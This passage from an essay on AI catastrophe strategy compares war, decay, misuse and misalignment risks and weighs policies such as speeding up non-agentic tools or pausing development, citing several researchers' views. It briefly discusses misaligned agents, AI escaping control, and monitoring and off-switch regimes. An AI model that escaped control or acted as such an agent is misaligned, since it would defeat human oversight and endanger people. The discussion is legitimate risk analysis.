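| Worldwide totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high | One group uses surveillance and persuasion to impose its values permanently |
| Decay | High | Moderate to low | Failures in linked AI systems spread through banks and hospitals |

Martin considers war the greatest threat because he sees clear, plausible ways it could cause enormous destruction. He thinks decay is more likely, but sees no obvious way for it to destroy humanity's future unless dangerous weapons also spread. His idea of decay resembles Barak's "hot mess", but Barak considers such a mess the most probable route to disaster. Martin made these intuitive ratings to help researchers choose what to study next.

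Martin expects AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks first, and a non-agentic tool could help with both. Autonomous drones and automated military command come later on his list, and both require agents. Building tools first would therefore delay some of the causes of war he describes and could bring others forward.

### When a remedy for one danger worsens another

The best use of the next year of effort depends on how much it can reduce each risk as well as how large each risk is. If the same effort could cut a 10 per cent risk of misalignment to 9 per cent or a 6 per cent risk of misuse to 3 per cent, it should go to reducing misuse, provided the two catastrophes are equally bad. Bengio thinks technical research can make great progress on misalignment, but that misuse needs international agreements. MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers, so it wants a halt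 instead.

Work to reduce one danger can also increase the other, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue of many alignment methods. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, and the ease with which people could then create dangerous technologies, even if no AI ever escaped control. He argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards that power by making AI more useful. He also thinks that many people wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find rogue AI implausible.

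Barak is more hopeful about alignment, since the AI monitors he wants for courts and legislatures would have to be trustworthy. He worries more about the side effects of control, including that very intrusive checks on AI projects could concentrate power. MIRI's proposed "off switch" would concentrate power, because governments would have to track the relevant hardware and restrict advanced work to a few monitored sites. But the same system could stop a criminal group from training a dangerous model.

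### Which judgements favour which policy

A preference for or against speeding up tools depends on several of these judgements together.

| Policy | Judgements that favour it |
|---|---|
| Speed up tools | Misaligned agents are a large and permanent danger; misuse of tools is rarer or easier to recover from; defences will speed up too; tools will stay tools for years; nobody can hold agents back directly |
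| Build tools without haste | Capable predictors are possible and useful; misuse is a serious danger and defences are slow; governments can hold agents back while people prepare |
| Slow both tools and agents | Misuse and misalignment are both serious; people would soon turn tools into agents; governments can agree on limits and verify them |

Whether to speed up tools or build them without haste can depend on how bad a misuse catastrophe would be compared with a misalignment catastrophe. In the worked example from the discussion of timing, speeding up tools was worthwhile only if the misuse hazard stayed below about 1.45 per cent a year. That limit rises to about 3.1 per cent if a misuse catastrophe is half as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, and falls to about 0.7 per cent if it is twice as bad. Someone who shares Davidson's suspicion about human rulers should therefore be much more reluctant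 to speed up tools than someone who shares MIRI's expectation of extinction.

But a strong fear of misalignment doesn't always lead people to support non-agentic tools. MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, and would see little value in a faster predictor that someone could soon build into an agent. Bengio wants to speed up LawZero's research, but he also wants treaties and shared control, so his position is closer to building tools without rushing. Aguirre's proposed limits on autonomy and computing power would also allow tools without speeding up their development.

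Barak's views do not clearly support any of the three. If misalignment is bounded and developers can shrink it, there is less reason to avoid agents. He favours releasing capable models widely with strong monitoring. He would keep a verified pause as an option, mainly to let safety research catch up, but is not sure society would use the extra time well. He thinks governments may respond to AI slowly, as they have to climate change, rather than quickly, as they did to Covid-19. A pause on new models could also make companies compete harder to sell their existing ones and protect the current leaders from newcomers.

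These difficulties matter most to someone who wants to slow both tools and agents but does not believe that countries could verify an agreement. That person may reluctantly support speeding up a few tools that help with defence or verification, but oppose faster work on general predictors.
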